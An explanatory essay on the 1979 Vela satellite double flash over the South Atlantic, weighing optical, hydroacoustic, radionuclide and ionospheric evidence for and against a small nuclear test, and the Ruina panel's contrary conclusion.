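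Background light can undermine this check. Sunlight reflected from the earth and from parts of the satellite also reached the sensors, and was much stronger than a typical signal. The electronics normally cancelled this background, but stopped doing so once a bhangmeter had triggered. As the satellite turned, the background could then drift up or down, adding to the recording or subtracting from it. This background modulation usually became noticeable after about 100 milliseconds and could affect the two sensors differently. When the Ruina panel plotted 12 earlier explosions recorded by Vela 6911, it ended each curve where the drift began. In 1979 the two sensors agreed during the first pulse but diverged during the second, and specialists still dispute whether a nearby object or an unusually early drift was responsible.

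### Estimating yield from the timing

A larger explosion makes a larger fireball, which takes longer to cool and become transparent, so the minimum and the second peak both come later. The handbook's chapter *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects* gives a formula for the time of the second peak in explosions below 15,000 feet, where t is in seconds and W is the yield in kilotons:

t ≈ 0.0417 × W^0.44

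In the 1979 signal the second peak came at 53 milliseconds. If the signal came from a nuclear explosion in the air, rearranging the formula gives

W ≈ (0.053 / 0.0417)^(1/0.44) ≈ 1.7 kilotons

The minimum, at 5 milliseconds, provides another estimate. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions* puts the increase in both times at roughly the 0.4 power of the yield, so the 19-kiloton Nevada test, with its minimum at 12 milliseconds, can serve as a reference:

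W ≈ 19 × (5 / 12)^(1/0.4) ≈ 2.1 kilotons

The agreement between the two yield estimates is itself useful evidence of a nuclear explosion. The times of the minimum and the second peak grow with yield at about the same rate, so their ratio should stay nearly constant. It was 10.8 in the Nevada test and 10.6 in the 1979 signal. A flash from some other source could have its minimum and second peak at any two times, so the two methods would be unlikely to give the same yield.

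The calculated yield is only approximate. For the Nevada test, the handbook's formula gives about 13 kilotons instead of 19. A 10 percent error in the time of the second peak also changes the yield by about 24 percent. The second peak is broad, so its exact time is hard to read. A time of 45 milliseconds would give 1.2 kilotons, and 60 milliseconds would give 2.3.

The height of the explosion adds to the uncertainty. When a bomb explodes on the surface, the blast reflects back into the fireball, making it develop roughly as it would in an air burst of twice the yield. A surface explosion of about 0.9 kilotons could therefore produce the same second peak as a 1.7-kiloton explosion in the air. Wright and De Geer also cite a 1980 analysis which found that the time of the second peak is a less reliable guide to yield below about 100 kilotons. If the 1979 flash was nuclear, one to three kilotons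 is a reasonable estimate from its timings.

### False triggers and zoo events

The Vela bhangmeters triggered hundreds of thousands of times on events other than nuclear explosions, mostly lightning and energetic particles from space. Analysts could dismiss nearly all of these from the shape of the signal. By September 1979 the satellites had recorded 41 double flashes, and the National Security Archive reports that later evidence confirmed all of them were nuclear explosions.

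That record is impressive, but it is less informative about a flash over an empty ocean where nobody expected a test. France and China carried out all the known atmospheric tests from those years at established test sites, where a double flash was very likely to come from a bomb.

Analysts called a small group of signals the zoo because nobody could explain them, and they were neither obvious false triggers nor confirmed explosions. Published counts range from about 70 to "several hundred", probably because people used different criteria, and one detailed study used 83. Even the lower counts exceed the number of confirmed double flashes, so knowing that a signal was unusual did little to show whether it came from a bomb.

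Most zoo events did not look much like explosions, and only a few had two separate pulses. In the study of 83 events, just three lasted longer than 100 milliseconds, and the two bhangmeters usually gave inconsistent readings. Some events that triggered only one sensor may have been particle hits, and some smooth single pulses were consistent with sunlight reflecting off a small meteoroid as it drifted through the field of view. Other events brightened within tens of microseconds and then faded slowly.

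Later satellites with different bhangmeters recorded similar sharp signals. In the mid-1990s someone suggested that tiny meteoroids were striking the inside of the sunshade, the tube that keeps stray light out of the sensor. A high-speed impact produces a flash, but critics thought it would be too dim to trigger a bhangmeter. Supporters replied that sunlight scattered by the debris could add to the light from the flash.

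Two American laboratories tested the idea. Browning's *Hypervelocity impact testing of spacecraft optical sensors* reports experiments at Sandia National Laboratories that fired projectiles of a few micrograms at about 7.3 kilometres per second, some in darkness and others with a lamp lighting the debris to imitate sunlight. Wright and De Geer describe how the Air Force's Phillips Laboratory used an electrostatic accelerator to fire much smaller iron particles at up to 38 kilometres per second. The laboratory also fired them at a bhangmeter lens and compared the results with computer calculations.

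The flashes in the Sandia tests rose as quickly as the signals in orbit and had similarly shaped peaks. The Phillips team also calculated that meteoroids weighing between 0.01 and 100 micrograms would hit sunshades about as often as the unexplained signals occurred. Sandia's projectiles were within that weight range but flew more slowly than most meteoroids. The Phillips projectiles were at least 10,000 times lighter than the smallest meteoroids in the range.

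Together the experiments make sunshade impacts a plausible cause of some zoo events. But the Sandia recordings were too short to show the slow fading seen in orbit, let alone a second pulse like a bomb's. It is also unclear how one impact could set off two bhangmeters with separate sunshades, as some zoo events did. Wright and De Geer suggest that electrically charged gas from the impact might have induced a signal in the second sensor's electronics.

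### After Vela

The United States also put flash sensors on satellites that had other purposes. By 1979 some Defense Support Program satellites, which mainly detected missile launches by their heat, carried bhangmeters. Navigation satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) later carried optical sensors and detectors for the radio pulse. Vela 6911's radio-pulse detector had failed by the time of the 1979 flash.

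There are enough GPS satellites that several can see any point on the earth at once. This makes it easier to tell a distant explosion from an object near one sensor, because a speck of dust beside one satellite cannot produce a flash at another thousands of kilometres away. The small differences in when the light reaches each satellite also show where it came from. Thick cloud can still weaken the flash.

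## Does the 1979 Vela signal look like a nuclear explosion?

The 1979 Vela signal looks like a nuclear explosion in most respects. It had two pulses with the timing expected of a nuclear explosion, and both of the satellite's light sensors, called bhangmeters, recorded nearly the same first pulse. But their readings of the second pulse's brightness differed, and largely for that reason a White House panel concluded in May 1980 that the source was probably not nuclear. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories thought it was, and the source is still disputed.

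### The two traces

Technicians at the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American detection system, found the signal during a routine readout of Vela 6911, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). The flash, later called Alert 747, occurred at 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979. The signal lasted about 380 milliseconds, with its minimum at 5 milliseconds and its second peak at 53 milliseconds.

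At the second peak, the light reaching the satellite was about 10⁻⁸ watts per square centimetre. If it came from the earth, 110,000 kilometres away, the source emitted roughly 1.5 × 10¹³ watts. Barasch gives 4 × 10¹² watts for a one-kiloton explosion, so the brightness is the right order of magnitude for a bomb of one to a few kilotons.

The two bhangmeters' raw traces of the first pulse differ slightly. G. H. Mauth of Sandia National Laboratories attributed this to two known faults of the less sensitive bhangmeter, which triggered later than the other and distorted weak signals. Wright and De Geer report that Mauth found "excellent" agreement through the first peak after correcting for both faults. The panel also accepted that the first pulses were nearly identical.

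No such correction was available for the second pulse. The more sensitive bhangmeter recorded a second peak higher than the first, which is typical of an explosion in the air, while the other recorded two peaks of similar height, which is typical of one on the surface. Engineers expected the two readings to stay five steps apart on the satellite's brightness scale, but the gap was wider during the second pulse. Wright and De Geer compare the signal with that of a four-kiloton French test in July 1974. The readings from the two sensors on another Vela satellite also diverged during that test, but only after about 100 milliseconds.

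No other satellite recorded the flash. Two other Velas were still monitoring the earth, and two Defense Support Program satellites with bhangmeters covered part of the same area. Henry Horak of Los Alamos suggested that the explosion was outside their view or that cloud had dimmed the flash too much to trigger them. Both explanations are plausible, but analysts had only two recordings, both from a satellite more than two years past its design lifetime.

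### The Ruina panel

The first outside experts to see the data leaned towards a nuclear explosion. The CIA consulted Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and the physicists Richard Garwin and Stephen Lukasik. They found the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere" (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). Garwin, who had worked on the design of the first hydrogen bomb, wrote in October that he would bet two to one on an explosion.

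President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, then appointed eight scientists from outside the government. Jack Ruina, the chairman, had once run the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The panel included Garwin and the physicists Luis Alvarez, Wolfgang Panofsky and Richard Muller. The Harvard Crimson's *Panel Still Considering Alternatives to Nuclear* also listed the X-ray astronomer Riccardo Giacconi as a member.

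The panel's written instructions, headed *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, were to investigate whether natural phenomena, perhaps two at once, had caused the signal, and to try to put numerical limits on the probability that they had. The panel was also to consider whether a technical malfunction was responsible and to review any other data that might corroborate the signal.

Muller recalled in 2019 that after the first briefings the members unanimously thought the flash was a nuclear test. But according to an internal *Evening Report* (1979) of 9 November, a week after the first meeting, they had become "somewhat skeptical" because some signals known not to be nuclear, the zoo events, resembled nuclear ones in important ways.

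The panel's main optical argument came from plotting one bhangmeter's readings against the other's. The first pulse of Alert 747 fell on the same narrow curve as 12 earlier explosions that Vela 6911 had recorded. The second pulse followed a different curve, as light from a nearby object might. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, Garwin (2019) listed this plot, the zoo events and the lack of confirming evidence from elsewhere among his reasons for no longer betting on a bomb.

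Press listed the same three grounds when he sent the final report to the director of the CIA (*Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, 1980). The panel had written that it could not compute the likelihood of an explosion, but its "collective judgment" was that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion". It thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Press added that the panel could not rule out a bomb.

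Panel members seem to have understood "probably not" differently. One told *Science* in 1980 that the panel had started with odds of four to one for an explosion and ended at four to one against, which still leaves a 20 percent chance of a bomb. At a conference in 2019, Muller put the likelihood "as close to zero as it gets" and attributed the milder wording to scientific politeness (Cohen and Burr, in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*). The optical evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Even if the plot was a fair comparison, it showed that something had gone wrong with half of the signal, while the other half looked just like a bomb.

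### Where the panel cut its curves

The plot was probably not a fair comparison, because the panel ended each of the 12 earlier curves where background modulation, the drift from reflected sunlight, set in, typically at about 100 milliseconds. The handbook formula puts the second peak later than that for any explosion above about 7 kilotons, so the plot left out the second peak for tests that large.

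The panel wrote that the sensors had never disagreed in this way about earlier nuclear explosions. Given how the panel had drawn the curves, this was true only before the drift began. The French test of 1974 shows that the sensors could disagree afterwards.

The plot is still a problem for the nuclear explanation, because the sensors disagreed within 53 milliseconds of the start of the 1979 signal, well before the drift normally began. For the nuclear explanation to hold, the drift must have started unusually early.

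Horak calculated that the background light falling on the sensors was a few orders of magnitude stronger than the signal at its brightest. If it was a thousand times stronger, a 0.1 percent change in the background would have added as much to the recording as the flash itself. The satellite turned by about 0.3 degrees in the first 50 milliseconds.

Tests of Vela 6911 after the event found early drift. The drift normally began 60 to 100 milliseconds after the trigger and rose steadily. In other cases it began at 10 to 20 milliseconds, and sometimes it rose and fell much too quickly for the satellite's 64-second rotation to have caused it. Wright and De Geer suggest the cause was vibration from worn bearings in the wheels that controlled the satellite's orientation. When operators on the ground triggered the sensors with a laser, the drift once began after only 2 milliseconds.

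Mauth also found that the drift was usually larger in the more sensitive bhangmeter. That sensor's second peak looked too high in 1979, as it would if the signal had drifted upward. He thought the drift "could likely be the cause" of the disagreement between the sensors, and that without it the signal would look like an ordinary low-yield explosion.

A memory fault meant that nobody could check this against a recent explosion. From July 1972 to March 1978, Vela 6911 lost the second half of every bhangmeter recording, everything after about 30 milliseconds. France and China carried out 20 atmospheric tests in that period. Between the end of the fault and Alert 747, the satellite detected only one explosion, a Chinese test in December 1978 that was too weak to trigger the less sensitive sensor. The last explosion that both sensors had recorded in full was therefore in June 1972, seven years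 before the alert. The panel's published report did not mention the fault, although secrecy rules may have prevented it.

Laser calibrations showed that both sensors were still responding as they had before launch. But the laser pulse lasted only about a millisecond, so it could not show how the sensors would record a second pulse lasting hundreds of milliseconds. A recording of China's October 1980 test, the last in the atmosphere, might have helped, but whether Vela 6911 made one has never become public. Even that comparison would have been imperfect, because the yield was about 700 kilotons, which puts the second peak at roughly 0.7 seconds, long after the drift would normally have begun.

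The early drift in later tests shows that background modulation could have caused the disagreement in 1979, but no one has a separate record of the background during those 380 milliseconds to confirm that it did. Wright and De Geer also don't say what proportion of the later tests showed early drift. The disagreement is strong evidence against a bomb if only one test in fifty drifted early, but hardly any evidence if half of them did.

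Late in its meetings, the panel heard about a related idea, stray reflections from the baffles around the sensors. It recommended further work but, without giving a reason, judged it unlikely that the idea explained the disagreement. In June 1980, five weeks after Mauth had proposed a physical explanation, Press told the CIA that the weapons laboratories had been unable to find one.

Press had a point, though, because the people who believed the flash was a bomb disagreed about what had happened to the second pulse. A study by Dale Sappenfield, David Sowle and Trella McCartor of the Mission Research Corporation, an Air Force contractor, raised the possibility of a malfunction. Mauth rejected this because of the laser tests, according to the National Security Archive. A Los Alamos team wrote in 1982 that neither cloud nor atmospheric absorption could explain the disagreement between the sensors,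 and offered its own model, which remains mostly secret. These scientists' agreement that the flash was nuclear would be more convincing if they had also agreed on why the sensors differed.

### Could sunlit debris have made the flash?

The alternative to a bomb is a small object near the satellite. It would have to have been more than 1.5 metres away and near the centre of both bhangmeters' fields of view, because the first pulses they recorded matched. It would also have to have been closer than 30 metres, because the second pulses differed.

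The object also had to move at less than 10 metres per second. The earth's gravity accelerates any meteoroid arriving at Vela's altitude to at least 800 metres per second, so the object could not have been a passing meteoroid. It would almost certainly have been a piece of the satellite.

Sappenfield and his colleagues calculated that a millimetre-wide sphere with a flat facet of about 5 microns could reproduce both traces. The facet would briefly catch the sun to make the first pulse, and the rest of the sphere would make the second as it moved away at one metre per second while turning about two axes. The sphere would also need a smudge, or a patch that focused the light, in the right place. A piece thrown off by the satellite's rotation would have moved at a tenth of that speed and in the wrong direction. The team calculated that the satellite would have had to shed more than its own volume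 before one piece happened to take the right path on its first pass, and called the idea "so improbable as to stress reason".

Two objects explained the signal no better than one. A pair of flat plates could match the more sensitive sensor's trace to within a factor of two, but could not match both sensors' traces at once. George Oetzel and Steven Johnson of SRI International, a research institute, estimated that two meteoroids would pass the satellite within about ten milliseconds of each other once in a billion years. Two analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency used the SRI work to put the probability of a single meteoroid causing the signal at less than one in a hundred billion.

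Each of these tiny numbers applies to one particular arrangement of objects, and the panel did not rely on any of those arrangements. Oetzel and Johnson wrote that data from the Pioneer space probes suggested other meteoroid models, which they had no time to assess.

The panel proposed that a meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked out a cloud of particles. The fastest particle or few particles would cross the field of view and produce the short first pulse, and a slower mass of debris would follow and produce the long second one. The panel never modelled such a cloud to see what signal it would give, and did not regard proving the idea as its job.

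Ruina apparently had doubts about it himself. Jerry Mullins, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, recalled him saying in 1985 that the panel had thought both the meteoroid and the bomb unlikely. Mullins asked why the panel had not drawn up a list of probabilities that added up to one. Ruina answered that his job had been to see whether there was any explanation other than a nuclear explosion. Muller objected in 2019 that this remark did not reflect the other members' views (Cohen and Burr). Still, Mullins had asked the right question, because something caused the signal, and an explanation that seemed improbable in advance can still be the best one available.

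Wright and De Geer tried to do the work the panel had left undone, using what engineers have since learned about high-speed impacts. Solar panels covered nearly all the satellite, and most solar panels are brittle. When something hits a brittle surface at several kilometres per second, up to 90 percent of the ejected mass comes off as relatively large, slow fragments called spall, which fly out at right angles to the surface. A thinner cone of faster particles leaves at other angles.

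Only the six panels next to the earth-facing side could send debris promptly into the bhangmeters' view. These panels sloped away from that side by about 30 degrees, so spall from them would head outwards at about 30 degrees to the bhangmeters' line of sight. The bhangmeters lost nine-tenths of their sensitivity at 10 to 15 degrees. The slow mass of debris that the expert panel needed to explain the second pulse would therefore miss the field of view. The fast cone of debris might enter it, but the cone consists of hundreds or thousands of particles, which have no obvious reason to arrive in two separate groups. Wright and De Geer expect the cone to produce a signal with a fairly steep rise and a slow decline.

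This is a good argument against a hit on a solar panel, although it relies on angles estimated from photographs and artists' impressions because no engineering drawing could be found. It is weaker against a hit on the earth-facing side, because debris from there would fly straight out, in the direction the sensors faced. A 1997 article reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the expert panel's idea as an impact on a sunshade that projected from that side. Such a hit would be rarer, since the target is much smaller, and the debris would still have to arrive in two bursts timed like the two flashes of a nuclear explosion.

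The panel also drew support from Pioneer 10, a probe that had crossed the asteroid belt, but the Pioneer data are too uncertain to give the debris explanation much support. The probe's optical meteoroid detector triggered about a hundred times more often than its impact detector. Tiny grains constantly hitting the probe and throwing off sunlit debris would explain the difference and make the same thing more plausible at Vela. But to produce so many triggers, the optical detector would have had to respond to debris from grains about 100,000 times lighter than those the impact detector could register. Researchers had also been unable to calculate an orbit for any of the objects the optical detector supposedly detected, and Wright and De Geer doubt that all the triggers were real flashes of light.

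### How strange a zoo event would it be?

If a nearby object did cause the flash, Alert 747 belongs in the zoo, and it is fair to ask how well it fits there. Wright and De Geer used the 83 events that Oetzel and Johnson had catalogued. About 39 were fainter than 10⁻⁷·⁵ watts per square centimetre, as Alert 747 was, and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If brightness and duration are independent, the probability that a zoo event has both properties is

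P = (39 / 83) × (3 / 83) ≈ 0.017

They then write that this "might be expected to occur once in every 5000 events", or once in almost 1,400 years of observation by a sensor. This is a mistake, because a probability of 0.017 means one event in 59. The figure of 5,000 appears to come from dividing 83, the number of events, by 0.017 instead of dividing 1 by it. The catalogue's 83 events cover 22.8 sensor-years, so a sensor would record 59 events in about 16 years, not 1,400. One would expect one or two of the 83 events to be both this faint and this long.

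The assumption of independence is also doubtful. All three long events may have been faint, which would make the proportion 3 in 83, or about one in 28, or none may have been, which would make it zero. Checking the three entries in the catalogue would settle this.

Brightness and a duration above 100 milliseconds therefore barely distinguish Alert 747 from the zoo events. Its duration of 380 milliseconds distinguishes it slightly better, since no event in the catalogue lasted longer than about 300. But finding none among 83 events shows only that the true proportion of zoo events lasting that long is probably below about 4 percent.

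The case that Alert 747 was not a zoo event has to depend on the signal's shape. Alert 747 rose more slowly than a typical zoo event and had a rounder first peak. The bhangmeters recorded matching first pulses, the signal had two separate pulses, and its two timings implied nearly the same yield. According to Sappenfield and his colleagues, no zoo event had a first peak like a nuclear explosion's. They knew of one non-nuclear signal with several pulses and a bomb-like rise, but analysts could attribute it to a known process.

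People who have seen the zoo traces disagree about how closely they resemble the double flash of a nuclear explosion. Muller said in 2019 that the panel had learned that "double hump pulses were common". The panel's report mentions only "a few" signals with two separate pulses among several hundred. Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff member who saw all the zoo traces in early 1981, wrote that none came close to the classic shape in duration and amplitude. Weiss is not neutral, since he has long argued that the flash was an Israeli test, but the published traces support his account. The panel printed two zoo events for comparison, both from a different satellite, Vela 7033. In one of them, the two sensors recorded the second peak at very different times.

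We can't simply give each of these features a small probability and multiply them, because some of them tend to occur together. A signal with a second pulse will nearly always last longer than one without, so counting both the second pulse and the duration counts much the same thing twice. A process that can produce two pulses may also tend to space them in a particular way. The consistent timing is probably the most independent of the features, because there is no physical reason for sunlight glinting off debris to match the timing of a fireball.

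Even a reliable figure for how rarely a zoo event imitates a bomb this well would have to be compared with the chance of a secret test with a flawed recording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Velas recorded 100 zoo events and that one in 10,000 would imitate a bomb this well. The chance of getting such an imitation is about 1 percent. Suppose also that there was a 5 percent chance that a state would secretly explode a small bomb in the satellite's view during those years, and a 20 percent chance that early drift would then make the sensors disagree. The chance of a secret test with a flawed recording is also 1 percent, so the two explanations are equally likely. If the chance of early drift were only 2 percent, the zoo event would be ten times as likely as the bomb. If instead only one zoo event in 100,000 looked this much like a bomb, the bomb would be ten times as likely. No published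 data are good enough to choose between these cases.

### What kind of bomb would fit?

Several groups tried to reproduce the signal with RADFLO, a program that calculates the early fireball and that its developers had already checked against American and French tests. They arrived at a surface explosion of one to two kilotons. Sappenfield and his colleagues fitted the traces from the two bhangmeters separately. If the less sensitive bhangmeter was right, the signal was consistent with a surface burst. Fitting both traces together required an implausible, though not impossible, source. Other teams also thought the less sensitive sensor was more reliable, which agrees with Mauth's finding that the other one drifted more.

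The first peak came later than in the French test, and all these groups attributed the delay to a large mass around the bomb. Enough material briefly holds most of the energy that would otherwise escape into the air as X-rays. In a calculation for a two-kiloton explosion, a mass of 8,000 kilograms delays the first peak to just under 0.3 milliseconds, close to the time the less sensitive sensor recorded.

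A bomb on a barge would combine a surface burst with a large surrounding mass. But the analysts chose the mass to fit the late peak, so the good fit is not independent evidence of a bomb. Sappenfield and his colleagues admitted that no low-yield American test had checked how mass affects the first peak. The calculation also assumes that the extra material behaves like air, unlike the seawater model in which the first pulse disappears. Nobody seems to have published a calculation for a steel barge.

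Earth-facing bhangmeters were already in orbit when France exploded a 22-kiloton bomb on a barge at Mururoa on 2 July 1967, so they may have recorded the flash. Wright and De Geer point out that the panel did not compare Alert 747 with this test. If a recording survives, it would show how a barge and the water beneath it affect the first pulse, although at a higher yield.

None of the 1980 reports, as released, shows a model plotted against the observed signal. Wright and De Geer made such a plot by stretching the time axis of a published one-kiloton curve by a factor of 1.3 to approximate two kilotons. The stretched curve matches the less sensitive sensor's trace fairly well, including the similar heights of the two peaks. This shows that a small surface explosion could produce that trace, and no one has shown the same for the debris cloud.

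### Replies and secret records

Nobody appears to have published a technical rebuttal of Wright and De Geer's article. The closest thing to one is a set of notes Garwin circulated in November 2019 before a conference on the event. He called the article a "Good paper" and did not dispute its account of the background drift or the memory fault. He still agreed with the panel's conclusion but wrote that his view was "subject to change if other evidence is available". At the conference he again called the signal an outlier from a source near the satellite. Muller and De Geer argued there about how many zoo events had two humps.

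The full set of zoo traces would do much to settle that argument, but only a handful are public. Censors removed details of weapon design and satellite performance from the 1980 studies, including some of Mauth's text and three of his diagrams, which might have explained how one impact could trigger both sensors. Donald Kerr, who led a separate CIA panel, reportedly said its members "had no doubt it was a bomb," but censors removed all the facts and discussion from the panel's February 1980 judgment.

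The Ruina panel wrote a second report in early 1981, after hearing new evidence in December 1980. Muller remembered it as about as long as the first. It was still classified when Cohen and Burr described the conference in 2020, and the National Security Archive had been unable to find a copy.

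## Did other evidence support a test in 1979, and why is it still disputed?

Two other kinds of evidence support a test: a burst of sound that American hydrophones recorded in the Atlantic, and traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep. Neither is decisive, because the full analysis of the sound is still secret and the iodine was close to the limit of what the detector could measure. Planes sent to look for fallout found none. Even specialists who are sure that a bomb exploded have no direct evidence of who set it off.

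### Sound in the sea

The US Naval Research Laboratory had 75 specialists study recordings from two underwater networks, one built to locate missile impacts and the other to track submarines. On 30 June 1980 it sent the White House a report of about 300 pages, which remains secret. The laboratory's director summarised the findings that December in a letter to the White House science office, the *Letter from US Naval Research Lab Director Alan Berman on Hydroacoustic Evidence* (1980). Wright and De Geer examined this letter and other released papers in their second article on the flash, *Radionuclide and Hydroacoustic Evidence for a Nuclear Explosion* (2018).

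At 02:43 UTC, 110 minutes after the flash, three hydrophones near Ascension Island recorded a sudden burst of sound. The small differences in its arrival times showed that it came from the south-south-west, at a bearing of 198 degrees, give or take 10. Sound spreads out in time as it travels, and the amount of spreading suggested a path of about 10,000 kilometres. Sound in the sea covers 1.5 kilometres per second, so the journey took

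10,000 / 1.5 ≈ 6,670 seconds ≈ 111 minutes

and began at about 00:52, the minute of the flash. This match is less exact than it looks, because an error of 5 percent in the path length would move the starting time by more than five minutes.

The signal's direction also needs explaining. The laboratory placed the explosion in shallow water near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African pair (Prince Edward and Marion) about 2,200 kilometres south-east of Cape Town. But these islands are south-east of Ascension, and only 6,600 kilometres from it. Wright and De Geer suggest that the hydrophones recorded an echo from an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands. They chose the ridge to fit the data, but a path by way of it is geometrically plausible. It is about 10,000 kilometres long and reaches Ascension from a bearing of 189 degrees, within the margin of error.

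Sound travelling directly from the islands should have arrived earlier, at about 02:06. A White House staff member told a reporter that a weak signal was followed by a stronger one, and that the laboratory's analysis relied on the stronger. An undersea mountain on the direct path, which rises to within tens of metres of the surface, could have weakened the first signal. The weak signal's arrival time is not public, but if it was 02:06, a coincidence would be hard to believe.

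The Ruina panel described the sounds as only a few decibels above the noise. It counted 176 signals above the background in 156 hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one falling within a given ten minutes by coincidence is about 17 percent. But Berman described a signal about 300 times stronger than the noise, with no other like it in the 30 days before or after. At a rate of one such signal in 60 days, the chance is about 1 in 8,600.

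Wright and De Geer think the two groups may have been discussing different signals, or different stations, since a noisier naval station at Argentia in Newfoundland also recorded something. It is also possible that the laboratory's analysts made the signal look rare by setting their limits on loudness and duration after seeing it. Those limits were among the five conditions a signal had to meet to be counted as similar.

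Earthquakes, volcanoes and icebergs make sounds that cross oceans, but these usually last longer than the 8 to 32 seconds the laboratory allowed for. Seismic catalogues list no earthquake near the islands that day, although distant land stations could have missed a small one. Marion Island's volcano erupted in 1980 for the first time in recorded history, but nobody reported any activity there in September 1979.

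The laboratory's comparison with French tests in the Pacific is weaker. It concluded from the signal's frequencies that the explosion took place over water 10 to 20 metres deep, as in an atoll's lagoon. But the shelf between the two islands is 50 to 200 metres deep and does not resemble a lagoon. Wright and De Geer concede that the French tests may be a poor guide. They instead cite calculations that a one-kiloton explosion 50 metres above deep water puts as much sound into the ocean's sound channel as 10 to 50 kilograms of explosive set off within the channel. Hydrophones off Chile have detected a 34-kilogram charge from 16,300 kilometres away, so a small nuclear bomb at the surface should have been detectable.

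The State Department's *Nuclear Event in the South Atlantic* (1979) records a British diplomat's report that acoustic tapes from Rarotonga in the Cook Islands had given "negative results". But Rarotonga is more than 10,000 kilometres from the Prince Edward Islands, and the memorandum does not give the smallest explosion the Rarotonga instruments could detect.

### Iodine in Australian sheep

Iodine-131 is a fission product with a half-life of eight days. Rain washes it onto grass, sheep eat the grass, and their thyroid glands concentrate the iodine. In 1979 Roger Melick, a Melbourne doctor, was sending about a dozen glands a month from the city's slaughterhouse to Lester Van Middlesworth at the University of Tennessee. Their programme had run since 1958. The sheep in the October sample died on 22 October, three days before American television broke the news of the flash. Two more samples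 followed on 5 and 12 November, the first probably at Van Middlesworth's request.

Van Middlesworth put the glands in a detector surrounded by four inches of lead and counted gamma rays with an energy of 364.5 kiloelectronvolts (keV), the main line of iodine-131. His first count of the October sample gave about 0.7 picocuries per gram, or one and a half decays a minute in each gram of tissue. Wright and De Geer estimate 1.9 picocuries per gram from his more detailed spectrum. He had found between 100 and 1,000 picocuries per gram after French atmospheric tests. His first impression in 1979 was that there was no iodine-131.

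One would expect a weak signal after such delays. If the iodine fell with the rain on 26 September, about nine-tenths of it would have decayed by 22 October. The glands then took three weeks to reach the detector, and five-sixths of the remaining iodine would have decayed in that time.

In the detailed spectrum of the October sample, the iodine peak stands about 300 counts above a background of roughly 1,100 counts in each of four channels. Random counts fluctuate by about their square root, and subtracting a measured background doubles the variance, so the size of the peak in standard deviations is

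300 / √(2 × 4 × 1,100) ≈ 3.2

In 1980, Van Middlesworth put the excess at six standard deviations, the Naval Research Laboratory at five, and Harold Beck of the Department of Energy at one. In February 1981, after agreeing on how to treat the background, all three settled on 3.1. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in a thousand measurements.

That agreement settled whether there was a peak, but not its cause. Beck worried about radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and building materials. One of its decay products emits gamma rays at 352 keV, which a detector of this kind can barely separate from those of iodine-131. When Van Middlesworth measured the glands again in February and August 1980, the signal had gone. This rules out long-lived contamination such as radium in the tissue, but is weaker evidence against radon in the laboratory air,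 which varies from day to day. Weekly measurements would have been better, since iodine-131 should halve every eight days.

Wright and De Geer added the spectra of all three samples to reduce the noise. The sum also shows a smaller peak near 637 keV, where iodine-131 has a second line. The four main peaks fit a straight energy scale almost perfectly if two of them come from iodine. On balance iodine is the better explanation, though the second peak is too large relative to the first.

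Iodine-131 can also come from hospitals and reactors. When Van Middlesworth found small amounts in Welsh sheep in 1978 and 1979, investigators checked whether slaughterhouse workers had received medical iodine and whether a reactor had leaked. Wright and De Geer considered civilian sources for the Australian iodine and judged a nuclear explosion the only realistic source. Van Middlesworth's ledgers survive in an archive in Las Vegas. Counting how often Melbourne sheep had a similar peak in months without a test would show how unusual this one was.

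American government meteorologists and the Naval Research Laboratory calculated that air five kilometres above Marion Island on 22 September would have crossed south-eastern Australia on the 26th. About five millimetres of rain fell that day on the pastures that supplied the slaughterhouse. The wind path is consistent with a test near the islands but does little to confirm the location, because the calculation started there and the prevailing westerlies would carry debris towards Australia from much of the Southern Ocean.

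Air monitors on the ground in Australia and New Zealand found no iodine-131, but this is weak evidence against a test. Wright and De Geer calculate that the concentration was far too low for the monitors to detect. The plume would also have passed south of New Zealand, according to the NZ Herald.

### Missing fallout and a false alarm

A report of fission products in New Zealand rainwater briefly seemed to provide the missing proof of a test, but it was retracted after ten days. The country's Institute of Nuclear Sciences reported in November 1979 that it had found short-lived fission products in rainwater collected between 1 August and 28 October. *The South Atlantic Event*, a note written for senior American officials that month, recorded that further tests had cast "considerable doubt" on the finding. On 23 November the institute's director announced that new measurements, including one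 of a 150-litre sample, had not confirmed it. Other radionuclides had contaminated the original samples. Burr and Cohen published the telegrams that document the report and its retraction.

American sampling flights failed to collect any debris, which is a more serious objection to a test because an explosion in the open air normally leaves debris that planes can collect. The Air Force took several days to send its planes. John Deutch, who was under secretary of energy in 1979, called the delay "chillingly bad" at the conference Cohen and Burr organised in 2019. Wright and De Geer add that a storm was crossing the islands. Rain, along with seawater thrown up by the explosion, would have brought most of the debris down near the site.

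This explanation requires enough rain to keep the planes from detecting the cloud, but not so much that no iodine reached the sheep. That is possible because a plane must cross the cloud while it is there, whereas grazing sheep take in iodine over many days and a wide area. The flight records would show whether any plane passed through the air where the cloud would have been at that time. If several did, their failure to detect it would be substantial evidence against a test.

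The storm could also help explain why no other satellite recorded the flash, but the signal was bright enough that Vela 6911 must have had a fairly clear view. Weiss (2018) repeats a claim that the flash came from the last of several tests and that a sudden change in cloud cover exposed it. A gap in the storm would explain how the satellite detected such a bright flash despite the rain, but Weiss gives no weather record of one.

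### Disturbances in the upper atmosphere

That morning, the radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico detected a ripple in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. Nuclear explosions can cause such ripples, and this one had the right speed and direction to have come from the flash. There was about a one in 50 chance of it appearing by coincidence. The scientists who detected it never claimed that it must have come from the flash, and the Naval Research Laboratory rejected the connection, even though more evidence would have helped its case.

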